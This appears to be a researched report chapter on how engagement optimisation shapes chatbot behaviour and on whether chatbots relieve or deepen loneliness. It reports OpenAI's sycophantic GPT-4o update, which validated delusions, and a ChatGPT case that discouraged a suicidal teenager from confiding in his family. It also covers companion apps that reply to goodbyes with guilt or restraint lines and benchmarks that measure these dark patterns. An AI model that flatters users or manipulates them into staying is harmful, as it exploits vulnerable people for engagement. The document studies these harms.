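Rewarding longer conversations could favour some worrying replies. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* found that after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. After a chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient, the rest of the conversation was more than 50% longer. People who were already attached may both talk longer and invite such replies, but a reward model that learned only from conversation length would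 favour those replies even if they didn't cause the longer conversations.

Williams and colleagues note that a man died by suicide in 2023 after talking with a chatbot on Chai's platform. Based on published screenshots, they conjecture that the chatbot's replies could have resulted from engagement training working against safety training, but nobody has shown that the training caused the replies.

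### A user with two selves

More use can mean less benefit even if a company only wants to help its users. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a company to a party host. A guest has almost emptied a bowl of potato chips, so the host refills it. But the guest may have been eating without thinking, and may be hoping the host will take the bowl away.

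Their model describes a person with two selves. The reflective self knows what is good for the person overall and decides whether to open the app. The impulsive self reacts only to what is on the screen. The model is about feeds of posts or videos, but it also fits a chatbot if each reply counts as one item. It has four quantities:

- *v* is the average value of a reply to the reflective self, for as long as that self is interested.
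- *W* is the value of whatever else the person could do in the same time.
- *q* is the chance, after each reply, that the reflective self is still interested.
- *p* is the chance that a reply triggers the impulsive self, which then carries on whether or not the reflective self has had enough.

On average, a person who opens the app gets:

session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

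In each formula, the first term covers the replies the person wanted, and the second covers those they stayed for on impulse. Each unwanted reply lengthens the session and uses up time worth *W*, but brings no value.

Take a chatbot with *v* = 3 and *W* = 1. The company can change it to hold the user's interest for longer, or to make it harder to stop:

| Version | *q* | *p* | Replies per session | Net benefit |
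|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Hard to stop | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| Harder still | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 0 |

The second and third versions both raise the session from two replies to five. One more than doubles the benefit and the other removes three-quarters of it, but the company sees the same session length in both cases. If it keeps making the chatbot harder to stop using, sessions lengthen until the benefit reaches zero. Beyond that point, the reflective self expects to be worse off for opening the app, so the person quits, and the company sees one of its heaviest users leave suddenly for no apparent reason.

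People can also use a product more without benefiting more when nobody acts on impulse. A company may hold their interest for longer with items that are each worth less, such as a long series of instructional videos where one short video would do. An assistant that spreads a running plan over ten messages has the same effect.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement gives users close to the greatest possible benefit if little of the content triggers impulsive use and all of it is about equally valuable. Some content is both harder to put down and more worthwhile, so content that is slightly harder to put down can leave people better off.

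### Do return visits show that an assistant is useful?

A defender of engagement optimisation can still argue that return visits are good evidence that people find an assistant worthwhile. People are busy and can easily switch to another assistant, so someone who keeps coming back has probably found the earlier visits worthwhile. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) builds this idea into a model of recommendation systems, in which people visit more often when earlier visits were useful enough and less often when they weren't.

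In the two-selves model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so a return visit is better evidence of benefit than a long session. Chai's results fit this, since avoiding poor replies improved retention more than prolonging conversations did. Flattery can also drive people away. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who noticed it, stopped conversing with the assistant, and used it only for practical tasks.

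But a return visit shows only that a person expects some benefit, not how much. In the table above, someone who gains 1 from each session and someone who gains 10 both come back. Comparing many people helps, because those with better things to do leave first when the benefit shrinks. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore suggest watching the number of users as well as how long their sessions last. If sessions get longer while fewer people come, the product has probably become less useful and harder to stop using.

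Even this requires that people choose to visit. A notification at a weak moment, or a habit of opening the app in every lift, may bring someone back without their thinking about it. One way to check is to have the app suggest a break. If many people leave right away, they were probably staying on impulse.

People must also be able to tell whether the last visit helped them. This is easy with a recipe or a piece of code but much harder with advice about a quarrel, as the experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest. The man with the coffee van might not have received the bad news for a year, and he might have thanked the assistant every week until then.

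People also stop using some useful assistants. For example, the woman stopped practising once her Spanish was good enough. Return visits are a better measure of usefulness for ongoing needs, such as writing code at work, than for goals a person can reach.

The inference also assumes that the rest of a person's life stays the same. Suppose someone gains nothing overall from the "harder still" version in the table, because time away from the app is worth just as much. Then their friends drift away, and the value of that time, *W*, falls from 1 to 0.5. The formula now gives a net benefit of 3, so the person has a good reason to come back every day even though the chatbot is no better than before. If the hours spent with the chatbot caused the friends to drift away, retention will rise because of the harm.

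## What have deployed assistants done to keep people coming back?

In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that had brought users back more often in tests, although some staff thought it flattered people. The company withdrew the update within days. Around the same time, researchers found that popular companion chatbots often try to stop users from leaving. Current and former OpenAI employees have described what the company was aiming for, but outsiders know much less about why the companion chatbots behave this way.

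### The April 2025 update to ChatGPT

OpenAI's April update to GPT-4o changed how the model used memory, recent data and user feedback. Each change had looked like an improvement by itself, but OpenAI thinks that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

OpenAI changed how it used feedback by adding a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that the combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Adding a new signal can reduce the primary signal's influence even if the primary signal itself stays the same. For example, if the primary signal makes up 80% of the total reward and the company adds a new signal a quarter as large as that total, the primary signal's share falls to 64%. These figures are hypothetical because OpenAI has not published the real weights.

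OpenAI's behaviour tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test liked it. None of the tests before launch tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though others were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than these impressions and launched the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

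OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT‑4o on April 24 and finished the next day. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on April 28 it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

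### Return visits as a goal

The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). Unlike the company's account, the article reports that by April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure for the product team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT.

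OpenAI's engineers had made many versions of the April update to ChatGPT and picked a handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. A version that staff called HH performed best in the A/B test. Users preferred its answers and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to keep the conversation going and too lavish with praise, but OpenAI released it anyway. When one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential".

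OpenAI rewarded answers that people liked during training, then compared the finished versions partly by how often people came back. Choosing one version from a handful is much weaker selection than Chai's method of choosing among replies to every message, but it also favours whatever brings people back, even when no reward signal measures return visits.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the Times that the company tracks return visits as a sign that people find ChatGPT useful. The HH version of ChatGPT is a counterexample, at least over the length of an A/B test, because it did better on return visits but the company decided within days that it was unfit for use.

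### People who came to harm

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. One of the three was Adam Raine, a California teenager who began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and died by suicide in April 2025. ChatGPT sometimes suggested he call a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family what he was planning.

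The withdrawn update, HH, can't explain most of these cases, because it was in use for only a few days. OpenAI's leaders had been receiving strange emails since March from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as nobody else did. The version OpenAI restored, GG, dated from late March, and chief executive Sam Altman included it among the updates he called "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions. According to the investigation, a series of updates that increased use were to blame, and HH was only the most obvious of them.

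Like the chat logs of delusional spirals, these cases can't show how often a chatbot causes a crisis. But the chatbot sometimes made things worse. It told a corporate recruiter, for example, that he had invented a formula that would break the internet and that he should warn national security agencies.

### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let concerns about a model's personality block a release even when the A/B results look good. Under that rule, the testers' doubts about HH could have blocked its release.

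GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Researchers at MIT also found an improvement, but GPT-5 handled people's feelings of addiction to chatbots less well. OpenAI added suggestions to take a break during long sessions and alerts for parents whose children indicate plans to harm themselves.

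Some users found GPT-5 cold. In October, Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and the company let people choose a friendlier personality. That month, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and wrote to staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo included a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI had changed how it tested its models, but it was still setting targets for product engagement six months after the rollback.

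### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users after they protested. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) collected reactions in Japanese and English. One Japanese user, who said "I cried all morning," described GPT-4o as a friend of the heart.

Much of the anger had more practical causes. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found signs of attachment or companionship in 402 of 1,482 posts (27%). Other users had spent months learning the model's quirks and building their work around it, or objected to having no choice. People can find an assistant hard to leave simply because they have put so much work into using it.

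Users' attachment to a model can make it harder to withdraw, even if the company considers it unsafe. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that users of a model tuned for emotional attunement may oppose its removal. OpenAI kept GPT-4o available for another six months, explaining that some subscribers had wanted more time to move creative work to another model and that some preferred GPT-4o's warmth (OpenAI, 2026).

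OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. By then, only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day, but only paying users could still select it, so that figure would understate its popularity among them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that people were trying to recreate the model for themselves shortly before its removal.

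The campaign to save GPT-4o was still going in October, when 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese technology report, described a new proposal that OpenAI publish the model's weights so that others can run it. Developers can still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, but that access will end on January 14, 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

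Users have also protested against the retirement of a much newer model, GPT-5.6. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports that fans called the news "painful" and considered GPT-5.6's replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior. Retiring any popular model might therefore provoke some of the anger seen over GPT-4o.

Users may not want more flattery than they get now. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that participants disliked extra sycophancy. They preferred newer models to older ones, but not because the newer ones were more sycophantic. That doesn't mean participants would prefer less flattery, since companies may already have settled on roughly the amount users like.

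### Companion chatbots that resist a goodbye

Some people say goodbye to a chatbot before they close the app. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found goodbyes in 11% to 23% of conversations in three datasets, and in more than half of some very long ones. A goodbye shows that the user wants to leave, so it is a good moment to test whether the chatbot lets them.

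The researchers audited six companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the chatbot, and sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". They repeated this 200 times per app, and two of them judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative:

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
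| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five was 37.4%. Flourish, which had none, is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. The audit is from 2025 and used short conversations, so the figures may not describe the apps today or how they respond to someone who has used them for months.

The researchers then tested five of the tactics on people. They had 1,161 adults talk for 15 minutes with a chatbot called Jessie and send a goodbye. Jessie answered with either an ordinary farewell or a manipulative line taken from the audit, and people could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated from 0 to 100 how much it would make them want to stop using the app. The results of both experiments are below, with each tactic's share of the manipulative replies in the audit:

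| Reply to the goodbye | Share in the audit | Time stayed | Messages sent | Wish to quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints at something the user will miss ("before you go, I want to say one more thing") | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Describes holding the user back ("Grabs you by the arm") | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer ("You're just going to leave?") | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
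| Complains that it is too soon ("You're leaving already?") | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Claims to need the user ("I exist solely for you, remember?") | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

The remaining 3% of manipulative replies ignored the goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues found that engagement rose as much as 14-fold, but from a low base, because people who got an ordinary farewell hardly wrote anything more. The most effective line kept people for about 80 extra seconds. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, this line worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, so it didn't depend on a long acquaintance.

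To find out why people stayed, the researchers asked them how they had felt just after Jessie's reply. They then checked whether each tactic had increased a feeling and whether people with that feeling stayed longer or wrote more. Replies that hinted at something they would miss by leaving made people curious, and curious people tended to stay longer. The manipulative replies also made people angry, and angry people wrote more but didn't stay longer, perhaps because they were telling the chatbot off. When Jessie claimed to need them, one person replied, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

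Enjoyment didn't explain any of the increases. In the experiment on conversation length, people who got the hint rated their enjoyment at about 57 out of 100, almost the same as those who got an ordinary farewell. Their curiosity was 15 to 18 points higher, but measured curiosity accounted for only six or seven seconds of the extra time, so it probably explains just a small part of the effect.

Politeness may explain some of the rest. Among people who wrote back after a manipulative reply, 43% replied politely and 75% repeated that they were leaving. When an assistant says "I want to say one more thing," people will usually ask what it is, as they would with a person.

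The tactics also differed in their risk to the company. Claiming to need the user or describing physical restraint made people much more inclined to quit, complain to others and hold the company legally liable. Hinting that the user would miss something kept people longest and did not measurably worsen any of these ratings. De Freitas argued in an interview for *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) that people are bad at noticing this tactic. Readers did rate the line as more manipulative than a neutral reply, but they didn't seem to hold it against the app. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026) adds that suspecting manipulation weakens the pull of curiosity, so warning people might help.

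These experiments measured minutes with an unfamiliar chatbot among paid participants, so they can't show whether such replies bring anyone back the next day. A person who has confided in the same character for a year might find "I exist solely for you" much harder to dismiss.

### Other features that bring people back

Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) classify manipulative chatbot features in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, written for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit. A dark pattern is a design that steers users toward what serves the company. Luria told Karpas that dark patterns in chatbots include emotional manipulation and a manufactured sense of intimacy that prolongs conversations. Many features that bring people back can also be useful, so they are harder to judge than a chatbot's refusal to accept a goodbye.

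Day, the chatbot studied in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026), opened conversations itself with lines such as "yo! how was the meeting?" It talked with 22 adults for a month and had a hidden aim for each conversation. Some participants felt pushed when Day kept asking how something had made them feel, and some felt it was taking over when it said it was bored and changed the subject. Learning about its aims afterwards gave some people a sense of control and left others disenchanted.

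The exercise coach in the Bloom trial also messaged users first, every morning and evening, and people credited the notifications with keeping them on track. A message about a walk the user has planned can help even if the user doesn't reply, while "How was the meeting?" only works if the user starts chatting.

Follow-up questions can likewise help someone think or merely prolong a conversation. HH's tendency to keep people talking is a little puzzling, because Meta's chatbot asked fewer follow-up questions when the company trained it to earn hearts. HH may not have learned this habit from users' approval, and OpenAI hasn't explained where it came from.

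Memory saves people from repeating themselves, but it also makes an assistant harder to replace, since a competitor would have to learn about them from scratch. Some companion apps also show an affection score that rises as the user chats with a character, and a higher score may unlock new behaviour. These scores are easier to judge than memory because they reward chatting about anything, and it is hard to see what purpose that serves besides keeping people chatting.

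Always-on personal agents, such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, could make product engagement even harder to interpret. An agent that works in the background has good reasons to contact its user, such as a late train, and may save the user from opening several other apps.

### Benchmarks of manipulative behaviour

Researchers have started testing general-purpose assistants for such behaviour. *Pingquanqi (Equalizer)* (2026) reports that 48% of responses from 14 models contained at least one dark pattern in DarkBench, a 2025 benchmark with 660 prompts. According to ForkLog, in HumaneBench, a late-2025 benchmark of 15 models, models encouraged people to keep chatting even after hours of conversation. Ten of the 15 became harmful when instructed to ignore humane principles. A company that builds an app on someone else's model could therefore undo much of the model's good behaviour with a system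 prompt.

Newer models do better on some of these tests. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) wrote a code of conduct for chatbots and checked 26 models against it, using 969 opening messages taken or adapted from real ChatGPT conversations. One rule forbids "engagement hooks", meaning tactics that extend the conversation, encourage return visits or foster dependency beyond what the user asked for. Other rules cover flattery, claims to have feelings, and offering the chatbot as a replacement for human company.

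xAI's Grok-3 broke the rules in 67.3% of checks, the worst result of all, while Grok-4.7, released 19 months later, broke them in 13.8%, the best. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra had a rate of 19.2%, compared with about 40% for GPT-4o. Anthropic's Claude Opus models barely improved between February and September 2026, from 30.8% to 28.6%, and the open-weight models from DeepSeek and Alibaba stayed near 60%.

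The comparison with GPT-4o is a little unfair, because Huang and colleagues built the checks from rules that GPT-4o and two other older models had broken. But GPT-6-Astra also beat GPT-5.5 from April 2026 (27.2%), which had no such disadvantage. The developers of the newest models could have trained on the opening messages, which became public in May, but Grok-4.7 and GPT-6-Astra also came first and second on 229 longer conversations that the researchers had kept private, so these two models' progress seems real.

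These rates combine nine rules, so a model could improve overall while using just as many engagement hooks. Failures other than engagement hooks were the most common. Across all the models, 63% of checks found that the model failed to disclose being an AI when the user seemed to treat it as a person, 63% found that it offered itself as a substitute for human company, and 54% found flattery. Breaking a rule doesn't prove harm, since the code sets defaults that an informed adult may override.

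A conversation can also drift toward dependence. In *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026), a language model played users who began with an ordinary request and grew more attached to the assistant over as many as 12 exchanges. The researchers ran 800 conversations with eight models, including some in which the simulated user never became attached, and scored each reply from 0 (keeps its distance) to 3 (actively encourages the attachment).

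Average scores ranged from 0.14 for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.99 for an older Grok model. Grok 4.1 Fast told one user who relied on it for decisions, "Yes, come to me first—I'm always here, 24/7, no appointments." Models from the same company scored much more alike than models of similar size from different companies, which suggests that a company's training choices matter more than model size.

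The ranking of the eight models is much more trustworthy than the size of the gaps between them. A Claude model, which might favour Anthropic, produced those scores, but GPT-5.2 ranked the models in almost the same order when it scored the same conversations. The worst model's score was 7.1 times the best one's with the Claude judge, but only 2.4 times with GPT-5.2. In 10 of 24 planned comparisons, the two judges' results also differed on whether the user's growing attachment had significantly raised the scores. The models date from the spring of 2026 or earlier, before the newest Grok did so well on EUDAIMONIA.

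All these benchmarks judge what a model writes. None of them measures whether people come back because of it.

### How much of this is deliberate?

OpenAI deliberately measured return visits, used them to help choose which version to release, and set a target for daily users. Chai deliberately trained its chatbots on signs of engagement. The purpose of an affection score is also rarely in doubt, because someone has to design and program it.

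The reported details suggest that OpenAI rewarded answers people liked and chose a version of ChatGPT that people came back to, and that flattery was a by-product some of its staff noticed in time. They don't show that OpenAI set out to make ChatGPT flatter people. The company had already listed sycophancy as a behaviour to avoid, and its own team objected to HH. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* goes further than these details support when it summarises the Times investigation as showing that OpenAI "optimized the chatbot specifically to boost interaction rates".

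The audit of companion apps shows what the chatbots wrote but not why. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that some platforms "actively exploit" goodbyes, pointing out that most of the companies earn more when people stay longer. But a language model trained on novels and chat logs may produce a tearful farewell without anyone asking for one. The researchers talked to popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, where users can write their own. A character written as a jealous boyfriend would probably object when the user leaves. And Chai, the only one of the five companies known to have trained its chatbots for engagement, had the lowest rate.

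In 2020, OpenAI's staff argued over whether to let Replika use the company's language model, after seeing how much some users depended on their companions. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

Companies can also test their own apps for such by-products. The audit needed only 200 short conversations per app, and Flourish's result shows that a companion chatbot can let people leave. If a company repeats the test, finds that its chatbot pleads with people to stay, and doesn't change it, keeping that behavior is a deliberate choice, whatever originally caused it.

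## Do assistants relieve loneliness or deepen it?

Studies of loneliness measure how chatbots affect the people who use them, which benchmarks of manipulative behaviour don't. Talking to a friendly chatbot can make people feel less lonely within minutes, about as much as talking to a stranger does. But the relief doesn't seem to build up over time, and two randomised trials suggest that regular use of AI leaves people lonelier, though perhaps not by much.

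### Relief within minutes

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, had people spend 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to another participant, watching YouTube or doing nothing. They told a further group that its chatbot was a person, and analysed only those who believed it. Everyone rated their loneliness before and after on a 100-point scale:

| How people spent the 15 minutes | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
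|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Talking to a chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talking to a chatbot they took for a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

Loneliness fell by about seven points both in people who knew they were talking to a chatbot and in people who talked to a person. The smaller fall after watching YouTube could have been due to chance. The groups were too small to show that the chatbot and the person reduced loneliness equally well. The person was a stranger from the same online job site, and a friend might have helped more.

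A later experiment with 1,381 people tested what makes a chatbot comforting. Everyone talked to GPT-4, but the model's instructions varied. A caring version lowered loneliness by 8.7 points, and a formal version that kept to the task lowered it by 2.1. A version that could only help with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion made no difference. People also rated how much they felt heard, meaning that the chatbot seemed to pay attention and understand them. The average rating was 71 out of 100 for the caring version, 25 for the formal one and 12 for the limited one. Feeling heard explained more of the drop in loneliness than the chatbot's competence did.

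The researchers assigned the instructions at random, so this is good evidence that tuning a chatbot to be caring can reduce loneliness, at least briefly. It is less certain that feeling heard contributed to the reduction, because people who cheered up for some other reason may also have rated the chatbot as a better listener.

In a separate experiment, De Freitas and colleagues had 314 people talk to the caring chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week. On average, their loneliness was about six points lower after a session than before it. Their scores fell over the week too, but no faster than those of a comparison group that only answered the loneliness questions each day. The published version of the paper, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), describes the reductions as "momentary".

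The researchers suggest that people may have found the daily questions themselves caring. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) mentions a New York pilot in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported less loneliness. That is encouraging, but some of the improvement may likewise have come from being in a programme that took an interest in them.

### Two weeks with a chatbot or a fellow student

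*Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) took up the harder question of whether relief lasts. The study followed 296 students for two weeks of their first semester at university. Some texted a randomly chosen fellow first-year every day. Others chatted with Sam, a chatbot the researchers designed to be consistently supportive, using findings from relationship science. The rest wrote a one-sentence journal entry each day.

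Loneliness fell only among the students who texted each other, by about 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Chatting with Sam, a chatbot, worked no better than writing in a journal, even though Sam showed more empathy than the students did, according to the University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026).

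This is consistent with the earlier experiments, which measured loneliness just after a chat. A student could feel better every evening after talking to Sam and still know nobody on the course two weeks later.

PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness* notes that the paired students had briefly met in person and that about a third swapped contact details. The fellow students were therefore possible friends, an advantage over the chatbot that had little to do with how well they wrote. The comparison is fair for a university deciding how to help its new students, and pairing them up costs very little, but it is less relevant to a housebound person who has nobody to be paired with. The students were also not very lonely to begin with, which left less room for the chatbot to help.

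Two four-week trials, by Fang and colleagues and by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), varied the chatbot's manner but gave every participant a chatbot, so they provide better evidence about dependence than about whether talking to AI is better than not talking to it.

### A month of personal conversations

The largest trial found harm. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked a random half of their French participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. Osmonbekov reports a total of 12,365 adults.

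At the end of the study, the people asked to talk to AI were lonelier and less satisfied with life than the others, and reported more depressive feelings. They also ate more dinners alone and spent less time with friends and family. Yet they rated the conversations as pleasant.

*Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), the plan for the trial, set out competing predictions. Talking to AI might help people put their worries into words or keep them dwelling on their problems. It might give them the confidence to see more of their friends, or it might take their friends' place. The results fit the more pessimistic prediction in both cases. Fréget told Osmonbekov that some conversations may reinforce grievances and leave people less inclined to go out or call somebody. That would fit the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, in which flattery made people less willing to repair a quarrel.

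The effects may be small, however. The researchers planned a sample large enough to detect a difference of about 0.06 standard deviations, which few people would notice in their own lives.

The instructions may also have caused some of the harm. Participants had to discuss their feelings, goals or concerns with a chatbot every day, and no group did the same with a diary or a friend. The trial therefore can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of spending a month thinking about one's troubles. People who turn to a chatbot only when they need it might fare better.

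### Lonely people choose chatbots

Surveys often find that people who talk to AI for company are lonelier than other people. CRÉDOC, a French research centre, found that 40% of those who use AI this way always or often feel alone, compared with 18% of everyone else. *Relationship between use of AI conversation tools and loneliness discovered* (Bükow, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a German survey of nearly 3,300 adults, especially among men and young people.

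Lonely people have more reason to seek company from AI, and this alone could produce CRÉDOC's figures. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 people are lonely, and that AI has no effect on anyone's loneliness. If 20% of the lonely people and 7.5% of the rest talk to AI for company, 40 of the 100 users are lonely (40%), compared with 160 of the 900 non-users (18%).

AI could even have helped. If 50 of the 100 users had been lonely when they started and 10 had since recovered, 40% would still have been lonely when surveyed.

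Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American users of the companion chatbot app Character.AI for *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. Of these users, 237 also shared their chats. People with fewer close contacts were more likely to use the app mainly for companionship, and people who used it mainly for companionship reported lower well-being, measured by questions about loneliness, social support, mood and satisfaction with life.

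Companionship use was more strongly linked to lower well-being among people who chatted intensively or were more willing to share personal information. The result for sharing is surprising because confiding in other people tends to go with higher well-being (Stanford University, 2026). One explanation is that a chatbot can't confide in return or may respond badly to a serious problem. Another is that people who are having a hard time have more to confide.

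The survey took place at one point in time, so it can't show which explanation is right, but it gives two reasons to look beyond the amount of use. Heavier use of Character.AI in general was associated with higher well-being, and only use for companionship was associated with lower well-being. Zhang and colleagues also found no evidence that having few friends mattered less to people who used companions, as it should if companions made up for missing friends.

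### Following people for a year

Repeated surveys can help show whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), the psychologists Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. They surveyed the participants four times and let them use chatbots as they normally would, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*.

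Folk and Dunn found that when people used chatbots more for social purposes, they tended to feel more emotionally isolated later, though that finding rests on a single question. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

Loneliness may well lead people to chatbots that then make it worse, as Folk and Dunn suggest, but they urge caution because their analyses were exploratory. Chatbot use can also come before an increase in loneliness without causing it. For example, a failing marriage might lead a woman to start confiding in a chatbot in March and leave her lonelier by July, after she has moved out.

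A second year-long study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), examined whether chatbot users see less of other people. It surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used the chatbots more intensively at the start used them more for companionship a year later, even after adjusting for their initial companionship use. This suggests that people can come to use chatbots for companionship without having looked for it.

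At the second survey, people who were more involved with the chatbots spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the loss of human contact mainly explains the link between chatbots and lower well-being, but their estimates support a weaker claim. For intensity of use, the part of the link that runs through in-person contact is −0.02, and the rest is −0.06. The second figure isn't statistically significant, but if both estimates are right, less human contact explains only about a quarter to a third of the link.

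Zhang and colleagues measured in-person contact only in the second survey, alongside the final measures of chatbot use and well-being. So they can't tell whether people saw less of their friends because of the chatbot or turned to the chatbot because they were seeing less of their friends. People who answered the second survey had started with lower well-being and less intensive chatbot use than those who didn't. The researchers adjusted for such differences, but with 63% of the original group missing, the results depend heavily on that adjustment.

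### Two weeks without AI

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how AI affects people who already use it by paying 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants. They randomly assigned 306 people to stop for 14 days and 319 to stop for one day.

The participants all used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, but they weren't looking for a companion. About 84% used it most often for productivity, and only about 3% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection.

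A browser extension blocked 36 AI web addresses and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device. The comparison group gave up AI for one day, rather than not at all, so that both groups would feel they were in the same kind of study. Otherwise, the two-week group might have been more inclined to report the benefits they thought the researchers wanted to see.

Participants answered three main surveys, two shorter ones in between, and a series of brief daily ones. These are the differences between the two-week group and the one-day group, in standard deviations:

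| Outcome | Difference | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes |
| Support from other people | +0.10 | Yes |
| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 | Yes |
| Social interactions per day | +0.15 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 | No |
| Time spent socialising per day | +0.13 | No |
| Time spent working per day | −0.05 | No |
| Loneliness two weeks afterwards | −0.16 | Yes |

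The fall in loneliness was small. With a difference of 0.10, about 54% of the people who gave up AI for two weeks would be less lonely than the average person in the one-day group, compared with 50% if giving it up had no effect. The groups did not differ significantly in time spent socialising over the two weeks as a whole, but the gap between them widened over time.

People who gave up AI seem to have become a little less lonely, but giving it up had no detectable effect on their mood or broader well-being. Two weeks after the experiment, they also felt more competent and more autonomous than the comparison group. Competence and autonomy are both basic needs in self-determination theory, which supporters of encouragement often cite.

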